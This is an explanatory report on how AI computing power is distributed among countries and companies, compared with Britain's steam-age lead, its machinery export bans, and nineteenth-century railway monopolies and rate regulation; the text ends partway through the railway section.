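# The concentration of AI computing power: strategic risks, moral arguments and the record of earlier industrial transitions

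## What AI computing power is and who holds it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and one manufacturer, based in Taiwan, makes almost every leading chip. These are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which relies on company accounts, customs records and analysts' reports because the companies disclose little.

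People care about this concentration for different reasons. Strategists want to know what a state could do with such a lead and how its rivals would respond. Governments with hardly any chips ask whether the arrangement is fair, and some critics object less to the American lead than to the small number of firms behind it. Many of them compare the situation to an earlier one, such as Britain's steam engines, the telegraph cables, oil or the atomic bomb. Whether any of these comparisons fits depends partly on what sort of thing compute is.

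### Chips, data centres, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. The best known come from Nvidia, an American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) turned out to suit this work. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 on its release in 2022, and one AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which connect, power and cool them. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

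The chips are used for training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model. A developer starts with a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, feeds it data, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this for weeks. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time somebody uses it. One answer takes little computation, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, serves around a billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. Research and development includes the training runs that produce released models, but in 2024 most of its compute went to experiments.

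AI developers also need data and algorithms, but these can be copied for almost nothing, and the original owner still has them afterwards. The same is true of a trained model, which is why a developer can release an "open-weight" model for anyone to download. Chips, by contrast, are physical goods that must be shipped, housed and powered, and that can in principle be counted. Most importantly, a chip that is busy with one firm's work cannot do another's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore subtracts the capacity that Google rents to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from what Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns an AI laboratory of its own, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre, Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs. The deal took about a fifth of SpaceX's fleet away from its own researchers. Anthropic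 pays $1.25 billion a month for this capacity and part of a second site.

### A common unit

Chips differ so much in power that a plain count misleads. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sets out:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak operations per second ÷ the H100's peak operations per second)

The operations are arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a low precision that is adequate for AI work, and the H100 can in theory perform 1,979 trillion of them a second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform about two-thirds as many as the H100. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips on the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic came to about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

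The unit measures peak speed, but real speed also depends on memory and on the links between chips, and in the newest chips these have improved faster than raw arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute by the 8-bit measure grew 2.6-fold. Comparisons between countries with different chips are uncertain for the same reason.

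### Where the chips are

SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data center near Memphis, Tennessee, Anthropic uses it, and a Taiwanese manufacturer made its Nvidia chips. The question of who has computing power can therefore have several correct answers even for a single building, and answering it worldwide requires separate data on ownership, use and chip manufacturing.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate, from October 2026, of where AI compute is located. It used customs records to follow chips to their destinations and found that 72% of compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the method works because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. The American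 share of compute added in the first half of 2026 was higher, at 78%. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but weaker models made up much of its total.

Customs data can also be unreliable, because two countries can record the same trade differently. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Legal trade produces mismatches too. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* shows that in July 2025, under one hardware code, the United States recorded more than twice as much in imports from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded in exports to the United States. Across the three codes that cover AI servers and parts, the two countries' totals differed by only about 3%.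 They had mostly classified the same goods under different codes, so an estimate based on one code would have been badly wrong.

Another way to measure location is to add up the known large computing clusters. Federal Reserve staff did this with Epoch AI's cluster data, and their figures for July 2025 imply shares of about 69% for the United States, 18% for China, 4% for the European Union and just under 10% for everyone else. The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The staff treat the Chinese total as a minimum, but China's share could still be below 18%, because most American capacity is missing from the list too. I would rely on the customs estimate for the size of each country's share. The cluster list is more useful for showing change over time, as the two countries' listed capacity was almost equal in January 2022.

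### Who owns them

Hyperscalers are the companies that own data centres on the largest scale, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of five million Nvidia H100 chips, mostly in its own TPUs. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

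Epoch AI estimates these numbers from chip vendors' sales, taken mainly from their accounts, and divides the total among buyers using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates. Where the evidence gives only a range, it uses a computer model to draw many values from that range and publishes the median result. It defines ownership loosely, crediting technology companies with data centres that outside investors partly own. A sizeable minority of the world's chips is listed under "Other". The figures exclude unsold stock and smuggled chips, and do not show where chips are located, so a chip owned by Microsoft counts the same whether it is in Virginia or abroad.

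The count assigns rented chips to the company that owns them, not the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, own hardly any of the hardware they depend on, so nearly all the computing power they use is counted under other companies.

### Who uses them

In September 2026 Epoch AI published end-of-2025 estimates for the five American developers that it believes have the most compute.

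| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The quality of the evidence varies from row to row. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google and Meta, it is difficult to work out what share of the parent company's chips goes to its frontier laboratory (one that builds the most capable models of the day). Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and Epoch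 AI calls its figure for the split "pretty rough". No Chinese developer appears in the table. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) attributes this to how far the research has progressed, since its staff know the American industry better.

Converting these counts into shares of the world total requires an estimate of that total. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11% of the larger number and 14% of the smaller, hence the published range of 10% to 15%. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute, though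 their share is almost exactly half if the longer delay is assumed.

A great deal of AI compute is used for things other than training and running the most famous models. Recommendation systems use a large part of that. Smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest, but nobody has a full breakdown.

### Who can cut off the supply

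The supply of AI chips depends on chokepoints, stages of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls one can deny the product to others. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Like Google, Amazon and the chip designer AMD, it sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The fast memory packaged with each chip comes mainly from three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers in turn rely on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines, according to Epoch AI.

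The counts above do not name Taiwan or the Netherlands, but a stoppage in either would affect every owner and user they cover. This does not necessarily mean that the Taiwanese or Dutch government can cut off supply. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and separates the positions held by a country's companies from those located on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. The report notes that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. A state's ability to stop supply depends on its laws and its power over the firms. The United States has used both since October 2022, with export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips and, together with allies, to the machines that make them.

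When chips are scarce, those who can refuse to sell them gain leverage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, judges that chip production now limits the growth of compute and that American leverage has risen as a result. The United States also depends on China, which has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). China still looks more vulnerable, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

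### Why the figures differ

The 72% and 71% figures are close by coincidence. The American location figure leaves out the hyperscalers' data centres abroad and includes chips in the United States that belong to other firms, such as SpaceX. The ownership count also stops at the end of 2025, while the customs estimate runs into 2026.

China's shares of 10% by location and 5% by ownership seem harder to reconcile. Five per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is one million. Adding 660,000 for smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median estimate for the years through 2025, raises China's share to a little over 8% and closes most of the gap. This assumes that the customs method counts the smuggled chips, but it may count only some of them.

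Both figures exclude the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally permit, as Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling. The figures also don't show whose models run on the chips. Chinese AI models reach customers through American chips and cloud services too, and in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the infrastructure behind the American advantage helps those models spread.

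OpenAI is the clearest case of a large user of AI chips that owns almost none of them. Most of its 10% to 15% share consists of chips owned by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips. Adding this share to the hyperscalers' 71% would therefore count many of the same chips twice.

### Compute per head

The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people and hosts 72% of the compute, or roughly 17 times the world average per person. China has about 17% of the people and 10% of the compute, or around 0.6 times the average. All other countries together have 79% of the people and 18% of the compute, or 0.23 times the average. Compute per person is therefore about 75 times as high in the United States as in this last group.

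The ratio of 75 to 1 compares computing power on home soil, which people abroad can also use. OpenAI has about a billion users, roughly three times the population of the United States, so most of them must live elsewhere. They can use the same models as Americans, and American data centres handle many of their queries. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to who benefits from AI today, though a better one to who hosts the machines and whose courts and regulators can reach them.

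The average for "every other country" also combines very different places. On the Federal Reserve staff's partial list, the European Union had about 4% of capacity and about 5.5% of the world's people, so its capacity per person was roughly three-quarters of the world average. If that is roughly right, much of the rest of the group falls well below the average of 0.23.

### How fast the total is growing

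These are shares of a rapidly growing total. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate was roughly sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An older, often repeated figure of a doubling every seven months comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. It describes total capacity since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

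The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of what existed in December had been added that year. A country that held 10% in January and bought nothing would have ended the year with about 3%. A buyer's share rises if its compute grows faster than the total. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even with cheaper computation. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

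## Steam power and Britain's industrial lead, 1770s to 1914

Britain was the first country to industrialise and led the world in manufacturing for most of the nineteenth century. From the 1760s British inventors mechanised cotton spinning, found cheaper ways to make iron and turned the steam engine from a pump for mines into a source of power for factories. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine, and James Watt a steam engine that needed much less coal than earlier ones. Over the next century, in what historians call the Great Divergence, incomes in a few industrial countries rose far above those in the rest of the world, including China and India, which had done more than half of the world's manufacturing in 1750.

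### The size of the lead

The standard estimates come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who in 1982 worked out countries' shares of world manufacturing, including goods that people made by hand. A textbook page, Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, gives these percentages:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
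| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |

In 1880 Britain had roughly 2.5% of the world's people and made about 23% of its manufactured goods, about nine times the world average per person. The United States now has about 17 times the world average per person in AI compute. On this measure, industry was never as concentrated as compute is now, but the manufacturing total includes handmade goods, such as cloth and tools made in villages. Bairoch put Britain's share of the new factory industries alone at about two-thirds in the 1850s. This is probably the fairer comparison, and it is close to the American share of AI compute, 72%.

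Nobody recorded what Chinese and Indian households made in 1750, so Bairoch inferred it from population and rough assumptions about what people consumed. His decimals imply more precision than the evidence supports. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which prints his companion estimates of output per person, calls the data "far from perfect". The British rise and the Asian fall are large enough that big errors would not erase them, but small differences between countries in 1750 or 1800 mean little.

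Steam contributed little to this lead before 1830. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800 and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Britain had only about 165,000 steam horsepower in use in 1830, partly because early low-pressure engines burned so much coal. Steam's contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after Watt's patent. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses lags like this to argue that the spread of a technology matters more to national power than its invention.

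### Why Britain came first

Kenneth Pomeranz, who popularised the term in *The Great Divergence* (2000), compared England with the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, and found similar living standards until late in the eighteenth century. Both regions were short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England got around the shortage because it had accessible coal and because the Americas supplied cotton, sugar and timber that would have needed a great deal of land at home. On this account, England took the lead because luck and conquest gave it access to scarce resources. Zanella, in a thesis that compares the age of steam with AI, applies the argument to chips, rare earths and electricity.

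The economic historian Robert Allen (2010) puts more weight on prices. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that used coal and equipment to save labour could pay for itself in Britain and lose money in France. British inventors therefore had reason to spend years perfecting such machines. Allen traces this advantage to Britain's earlier success in trade. In his account, the lead ended because engineers cut the amount of coal an engine needed, which made engines worth buying in countries where coal was expensive.

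Critics of Allen's theory have focused on the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin several threads at once. Gragnolati and colleagues pointed out that the jenny would have been profitable in France too if French spinners had used it to produce more yarn rather than to work fewer hours. Allen replied that households worked only until they reached a fixed level of consumption. Pseudoerasmus (2016) doubts this in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, because other research suggests that families in this period worked longer to buy new goods. The historian Jane Humphries objected that women and children did most of the spinning, for low wages. Allen (2013) defends his theory against her objection with new evidence in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*.

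Joel Mokyr attributes Britain's lead to knowledge. Britain had many people who experimented, published what worked and improved one another's inventions, and it had mechanics who could build what they designed. Other countries had ingenious inventors too. Around 1750, the Frenchman Jacques de Vaucanson made a lathe with a slide rest, some forty years before Henry Maudslay did so in England. Such lathes became a basic tool of precision engineering, but France had fewer skilled workers to exploit them.

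The three accounts overlap, but they have different implications for a country without chips. If Pomeranz is right, such a country can do little except obtain them from others. Allen's theory suggests that the technology may become cheap enough to use without the original advantage. On Mokyr's view, chips would be of little use without people who know how to use them. Crafts's dates count against any explanation based on steam engines alone, because Britain was well ahead by 1830, when steam had hardly affected productivity. They count less against explanations based on coal, which also smelted iron and heated homes.

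### The bans on emigration and exports

Parliament tried for well over a century to keep the new skills and machines in the country. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the laws, beginning with one in 1695 on the frames that knitted stockings. An act of 1719 forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries and punished anyone who tried to recruit them. Later acts covered textile machinery, metalworking tools and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery, and in 1799 Parliament extended the ban on recruiting to coal miners. The official reason, according to Charles Babbage's 1832 chapter *On the Exportation of Machinery*, was that foreigners might use the machines to compete with British manufacturers. Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, thought the policy sacrificed the interests of machine makers to those of machine users.

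At first the workers mattered most, because few reliable technical books existed. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, bribing a skilled workman was the most effective way to steal an innovation. John Holker, a Manchester man in the service of the French government, spent decades collecting samples and tools and enticing workers across the Channel, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Routledge's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France kept acquiring both workers and machines despite the 1719 act. The best-known emigrant, Samuel Slater, left for the United States in 1789 and built Arkwright's spinning machinery in Rhode Island largely from memory. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who also emigrated, told his mother in 1817 that customs officers in Boston had asked how he got his tools out of England without swearing a false oath.

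Parliament ended the emigration ban in 1824 but kept the one on machinery, with exceptions that made little sense. Mark Philips, an MP for Manchester, described them in February 1841 in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*. Anyone could export steam engines and most machine tools. Machines for the early stages of spinning needed a licence from the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, and those for the later stages were illegal to export. Foreign buyers could therefore import the tools to make the banned machines, and each year British firms exported almost enough tools to equip eight or ten of the country's largest machine works.

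Smugglers exported the rest. The machine makers whom Philips quoted said smugglers charged an average of 25% of the value to get the machinery for a whole cotton mill out of the country. One exporter shipped 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth as "chaff cutters", a farm tool. Another, when refused a licence, told the official that the machine would leave within 24 hours anyway. Exporters also sent machines out in pieces. When customs officers seized some parts, the owners bought them back for a nominal sum, because they were useless to anyone else, and exported them again.

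William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, moved the repeal of the ban on exporting machinery in August 1843. According to Hansard, he calculated that foreign-made machines cost 20% to 30% more than British ones of equal quality, but that transport and import duties would offset most of the difference, so a foreign manufacturer who could buy legally from Britain would save perhaps 5% to 10%. Opponents of repeal had put the cost of machinery at no more than 5% of the value of the goods it produced. The ban therefore raised a foreign competitor's costs by between a quarter and a half of one per cent.

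Gladstone also argued that the ban had created the competition it was meant to prevent. Belgian machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although he admitted that 1838 was an unusually speculative year. When Britain relaxed the rules for cotton machinery, manufacturers in Zurich stopped making it because they could not compete with Lancashire. Some of his evidence came from machine makers who wanted the orders, but customs officials, who had no such interest, had been saying since 1824 that they could not enforce the law. Jeremy, who studied the Board of Trade's records, reached the same conclusion. Parliament repealed the ban that month.

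### How quickly others caught up

Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100, show the lead growing and then shrinking:

| | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 25 | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| Belgium | 14 | 28 | 43 | 56 | 88 |
| United States | 14 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 |
| Germany | 9 | 15 | 25 | 52 | 85 |

Britain was further ahead of all three countries in 1860 than in 1830, although by then British firms had been exporting machinery freely for 17 years, so the ban is unlikely to have been protecting the lead. Britain had an experienced workforce, established markets and a network of suppliers, which foreign buyers could not import along with the machines. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that foreigners who bought machines or designs often still needed British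 engineers to make progress.

The gap then closed within about two generations. Germany went from less than a quarter of the British level in 1860 to about three-quarters in 1913. The United States passed Britain in total output by 1900 and in output per person by 1913. Both countries gained on Britain because they grew faster, not because British output per person fell. Much of their growth came in steel, chemicals and electrical goods, where Britain's early start in cotton was less of an advantage.

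### India, China and the empire

India's share of world manufacturing, by contrast, fell from about a quarter in 1750 to less than 2% in 1900. Bairoch's index of its output per person also fell, from 7 in 1750 to 3 in 1860 and 1 in 1900. India's population grew much less than sevenfold in that time, so if the index is roughly right, total output must have fallen too, and faster growth elsewhere cannot fully explain the falling share. The last figures are too small to rely on heavily, since rounding alone could explain the apparent doubling to 2 by 1913.

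Indian weavers once supplied cotton cloth to much of the world. Lancashire's mills took their export markets and then, as ocean freight became cheaper, much of their home market too. Indian customers gained from cheaper cloth, while spinners and weavers lost their livelihoods. The United States and Germany protected their young industries with tariffs, but India could not, because Britain set India's tariffs and kept them low for British goods.

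British machines explain only part of the decline. About a fifth of the fall in India's share came before 1800, when Britain still made only 4% of the world's manufactured goods. The economic historians David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson attribute the earlier losses largely to the break-up of the Mughal Empire, which hurt farming, raised the price of grain and so pushed up the wages weavers needed.

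Britain began building its Indian empire before it had an industrial lead. The East India Company, a trading company with its own army, controlled Bengal by 1765, four years before Watt's patent. Steam made later wars easier to win. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, British steamships went up Chinese rivers against wind and current and attacked forts and fleets that had nothing comparable. But a steam warship could go only as far as its coal lasted, and Zanella describes how Britain turned Gibraltar, Malta, Aden and Singapore into coaling stations for the navy. In 1875 the British government bought 44% of the shares in the Suez Canal Company, which gave it a large stake in the shortest route to India.

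The industrial gap lasted much longer for most poor countries than for Germany. Bénétrix finds that less industrialised countries tended to catch up in manufacturing between 1920 and 1990, and that poorer countries industrialised fastest from 1950 to 1973. By then most colonies had become independent or were about to.

### Engels' pause

The gains were unequal inside Britain too. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich while their workers lived in misery. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, tested this against estimates of national output and wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage, meaning what a wage could buy, rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

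Allen explains the two phases with the standard growth model, modified so that saving depends on income from property. The new technology needed machines and factories, so capital was scarce and its owners took most of the gain. The annual return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Owners saved part of these profits and built more factories. Eventually there was enough capital for the technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

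Crafts disputes both the figures and the explanation. He calculates that Allen's own method gives a rise in output per worker of 39%, not 46%, and that the wage series Allen used shows a gain of 18%, not 12%. Other historians' estimates of the wage gain for the same years are much higher, at 46.5% (Gregory Clark) and 35% (Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf). Crafts prefers Allen's wage data to theirs, but even with that data, newer estimates of output narrow the gap between output and wage growth. On those figures, output per worker rose by 44% from 1770 to 1840 and real wages rose by 27%.

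His main objection is that living costs did not follow the prices of what Britain produced, because exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper. Wages therefore rose slowly relative to the prices of what workers bought, but by 40% between 1770 and 1840 relative to the prices of what their employers sold. Only the second measure shows how employers and workers divided the income from production. Crafts puts labour's share of national income at 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44%. Profits took a larger share in both accounts, but in Crafts's the landlords' share fell instead of labour's.

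On either set of figures, workers' living standards lagged behind output for decades, and some groups fared far worse than the average. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Their weekly money wage rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. The condition of industrial workers was still a pressing question in 1891, when Pope Leo XIII devoted an encyclical, *Rerum Novarum*, to it.

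Crafts wrote partly in response to economists who see Engels' pause as a warning about AI. He thinks they have picked the wrong example, since productivity grew slowly and labour's share did not collapse. Even if Allen is wrong about the 1820s, his mechanism could still apply to AI. While chips are scarce, their owners can charge high prices, and how long they can do so depends on how fast the supply grows.

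### The steam age as a model for compute

The comparison is now common, appearing in both government papers and anti-colonial essays. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers took it up in January 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The Council asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence, leaves the answer open, and treats American dominance as a goal. Its figure for the American share of compute, about 74% in May 2025, comes from the same partial list of clusters that Federal Reserve staff used.

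Some of their other evidence suggests a much narrower gap than in the nineteenth century. Citing Microsoft, they report that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024, but low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because of a lack of electricity.

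Critics of the technology companies use the same history as a warning. *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* (Common Dreams, 2026) compares the race for computing power and raw materials to the industrial revolution. The essay warns that if foreigners own the servers, algorithms and patents behind a country's banks, courts and hospitals, later generations will be "paying rent on their own minerals, water, and data". *The New Extraction* (Diallo, 2026) likens users' data to cotton that West Africans grew, Manchester mills wove and merchants sold back to Africa at prices the growers did not set.

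The comparison with cotton is imperfect because, unlike a grower who sells cotton, a country whose data trains a foreign model still has the data. Lancashire also bought most of its cotton from the United States, where enslaved people grew it. Gladstone noted in 1843 that the cotton trade depended on another country for its raw material. When the American Civil War interrupted the supply in the 1860s, mills closed and many thousands of workers lost their jobs. The United States now depends in a similar way on Taiwan for its chips.

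The two cases differ most in how easily the technology can be copied. A smuggled spinning machine could serve as a pattern for hundreds more, and with drawings, free access to British tools and a few emigrant mechanics, Belgium was exporting machinery by the 1830s. A smuggled AI chip doesn't enable its owner to make more, because that takes ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's experience in using them. The blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* adds that chipmaking equipment contains thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from third countries, and that the British state was much worse at catching smugglers than the American state is now. The failure of the machinery ban is therefore weak evidence that modern chip controls must fail. It is better evidence about controls on AI models and algorithms, which are even easier to copy than drawings.

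Ownership was also less concentrated in Britain's cotton industry, which consisted of hundreds of competing firms, each with only a small share of the trade, whereas five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. No single mill owner could have cut off a foreign country's supply of cloth. Customers also kept the British cloth they had already bought, but a firm or ministry that runs its work on a rented American model can lose access the same day.

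The pace of change is also much faster now. The American share of world manufacturing took forty years to rise from 7% to 24%, and a well-built mill could run for decades. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025 alone. A country could in principle catch up in a few years by buying new chips faster than everyone else, though unlike the Belgians it would have to find a willing seller. No rival of Britain could have caught up that quickly by buying factories.

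## Railways, telegraph cables, electricity and oil, 1840s to 1940s

Hundreds of competing firms spun Britain's cotton. The railways, oil refineries, telegraph cables and power grids that came later had far fewer owners, and everyone else depended on them. A farmer far from a river had to use the local railway to sell his wheat, and a merchant in Sydney needed a submarine cable to learn that day's price of wool in London.

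Building costs explain much of this. A railway company has to pay for its tunnels and track before the first train runs, and a second line between the same two towns nearly doubles the cost without doubling the traffic. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one supplier can serve it more cheaply than two.

### Railway manias and mergers

British investors rushed into railway shares in the 1840s. In 1846 alone, Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line. Then share prices collapsed, companies abandoned about a third of the mileage approved during the boom, and larger railways bought many of the weaker ones. In *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale*, List (2026) compares this episode with the current scramble to build AI data centres.

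The American boom was bigger and relied more on public money. The federal government gave railways land and low-interest 30-year loans. Tom Wheeler, a former communications regulator, writes in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* that the companies then borrowed again from private investors against the same assets. The historian Richard White told the journalist Derek Thompson that the men who grew rich from the transcontinental lines knew how to get subsidies and drain a company of its profits but nothing about running railways, and that they left the costs to shareholders and bondholders.

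In September 1873 the bank financing the Northern Pacific railway failed and set off a panic. About a quarter of American railway companies went bankrupt in the depression that followed, and many more failed after another panic in 1893. The track was still there, so bankers such as J. P. Morgan took over the failed lines, reduced their debts and merged them. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railway mileage, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Five companies own a similar share of AI compute today, 71%.

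Railways had the most power in places with only one line. Competition kept rates low between large cities, but railways charged more where customers had no alternative. In one case that reached the Supreme Court, the Wabash railway charged $39 to take a carload from Peoria, Illinois, to New York and $65 for a similar one from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Large shippers also received rebates. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, farmers suffered most because they did not ship enough to bargain.

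Farmers organised through the Grange, a rural association founded in the 1860s, and in the 1870s the state legislatures they influenced began to regulate railway rates. Lehrer and de Quesada Covey (2026), in *AI Needs a Grange*, recommend the movement as a model for communities that want more say over AI. However, the movement had limited success in regulating railways. Many state commissions were ineffective and some were corrupt, and in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the Wabash case that only Congress could regulate interstate journeys.

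### Common carriage and rate regulation

A common carrier must serve anyone who asks and can pay, on equal terms. English courts had long imposed this duty on ferrymen and carters, and in 1887 the Interstate Commerce Act wrote it into US federal law for railways. The Act required railways to charge customers the same price for the same service under similar conditions, and to hand goods on to connecting lines. They had to display their rates in every depot, so that a farmer could find out whether he was paying more than others, and give ten days' notice of an increase. They could not charge more for a short journey than for a longer one that included it.

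The act did not require a railway to let competitors run trains on its tracks. Common carriage gave customers some protection from a monopoly, but it did not create a rival they could switch to.

Congress also set up the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first federal agency to regulate an industry. Its five members could not own railway shares, and at most three could belong to the same party. The ICC could demand company records and strike down an unreasonable rate, but it could not set a new one, as vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* explains. A railway that lost a case over a 25-cent rate could therefore charge 24 cents and wait for the next complaint. By 1905 the Supreme Court had decided 16 ICC cases, and the railways had won 15. In one, the Court accepted that competition at the far end of a line made conditions there different, which excused most of the high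 charges for short journeys.

Congress strengthened the system slowly. A law of 1903 punished shippers who took rebates as well as the railways that gave them, and from 1906 the ICC could set maximum rates. American regulators came to calculate these from a company's costs:

allowed revenue = running costs + (allowed rate of return × value of the company's property)

Suppose a railway has property worth $100 million, spends $20 million a year on running its trains and is allowed to earn a 6% annual return on that property. Its customers should then pay $26 million a year in total. If it carries 2.6 billion ton-miles of freight a year, the average rate is one cent per ton-mile. The regulator still has to decide how much of the total the shippers of wheat, coal and other goods should each pay.

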